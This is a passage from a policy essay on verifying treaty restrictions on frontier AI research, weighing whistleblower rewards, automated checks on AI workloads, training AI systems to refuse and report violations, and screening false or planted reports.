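Secrecy will hamper a project less if AI systems can replace the staff it has to do without. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that automation could make reporting less effective. They expect some people to remain, such as the project's leaders, the workers who build and maintain data centers, and those who oversee the AI systems. But the leaders may have ordered the violation, and a maintenance worker may not know what the chips are computing. Secret research on chips that inspectors already know about might have almost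 no witnesses, though a hidden data center would still have some.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Once AI is good enough at this work, a secret project will no longer need experts, only computing power. The paper therefore also recommends automated checks on what AI systems are working on. Monitoring machines raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring researchers. But the checks would cover only chips that inspectors know about, so someone would still have to find the hidden ones.

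Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove this training but would then be another possible witness. This seems a useful extra safeguard against a company, but it would be less effective against a government that can find one or two loyal engineers to remove the training.

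### Should whistleblowers be paid?

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of the sanctions that result from their reports, as the SEC does with its 10 to 30 percent awards. They would raise the share if the sanctions were too small to make the payments attractive. A violator may gain enormously from cheating on AI rules, and a whistleblower may give up an unusually lucrative career in a small industry where everyone knows everyone. They say the reward must be smaller than the sanction. If a company paid a $10 million fine and the whistleblower received $12 million, the two could arrange the violation together and split the extra $2 million.

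Their own cases are weak evidence for rewards, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal procedure that could have paid them. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) provide better evidence in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*. They examined more than 5,000 lawsuits under the American False Claims Act, which allows private people to sue companies that defraud the government and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Three appeals court decisions had increased the potential rewards in some parts of the country but not in others, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

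Where rewards rose, whistleblowers filed 6.9 percent more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent longer investigating the average case, and a slightly larger share of cases ended in a settlement, so the extra lawsuits do not seem to have been mostly worthless. Employees were also no less likely to have told their company first. This is good evidence that larger rewards lead to more reporting, but the increase was modest.

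Dey and colleagues also found that whistleblowers' long-term income fell by about $6,500 a year, while their expected reward was about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of such losses. However, the researchers inferred income from the neighborhoods where people lived, which would miss someone who earned less but did not move. Both sums are also far smaller than what leading AI researchers can lose. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, put nearly $2 million at risk.

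Payment might also weaken people's moral reasons for reporting, which were present in nearly all of the 30 cases. Beri and Baker say that experiments on this have had conflicting results, and they judge that the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks.

Scher and colleagues warn in their commentary on the MIRI draft that governments may see rewards as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". Elsewhere in the commentary, they still suggest financial incentives for whistleblowers. By June 2026, Scher was calling the SEC program "a direct model" in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

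Much of the disagreement over paying whistleblowers can be resolved by separating violations by companies from violations by governments. If a company breaks the rules, its own government can pay the whistleblower from the fine, without involving a foreign power. But if the government itself is the violator, money from abroad would help a prosecutor portray the whistleblower as a paid spy. Asylum and replacement of lost income would then be easier to defend than a large bounty, though they would probably persuade fewer people to report.

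### False and planted reports

Rewards could also tempt people to invent violations. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. Companies would have less reason to obey the rules if they expected punishment either way. Baker and colleagues would pay only when investigators can confirm an allegation independently, which removes most of the profit from lying. Beri and Baker also propose an office to advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to report, which should prevent some honest mistakes.

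Dyck and colleagues and Dey and colleagues both found no sign that rewards for exposing fraud against the government led to large numbers of frivolous lawsuits. That result may not apply to a treaty, because a lawsuit takes time and usually a lawyer, while an anonymous online form takes minutes. Just two people have sent the SEC thousands of tips.

When most reports are false, even careful investigators can confirm more false reports than true ones. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the CTB receives 1,000 reports and 10 are true. Its first check confirms 95 percent of the true reports and mistakenly confirms 2 percent of the false ones. It would then have confirmed about 10 true reports and 20 false ones. A second check with the same error rates, using unrelated evidence, would leave about nine true reports and probably no false ones. The second check could use chip sales records, electricity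 use, satellite images or another witness.

The second check has to be independent, because a rival government could plant a report and forge documents to support it. That government might want to get inspectors into a military site or embarrass an enemy, so withholding a reward would not deter it. The American and Chinese veto over inspections would let those two countries block inspections prompted by true reports as well as planted ones.

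A false report could also help justify a military attack under the MIRI draft. The drafters could reduce this danger by allowing a single credible report to justify an inspection but not an attack.
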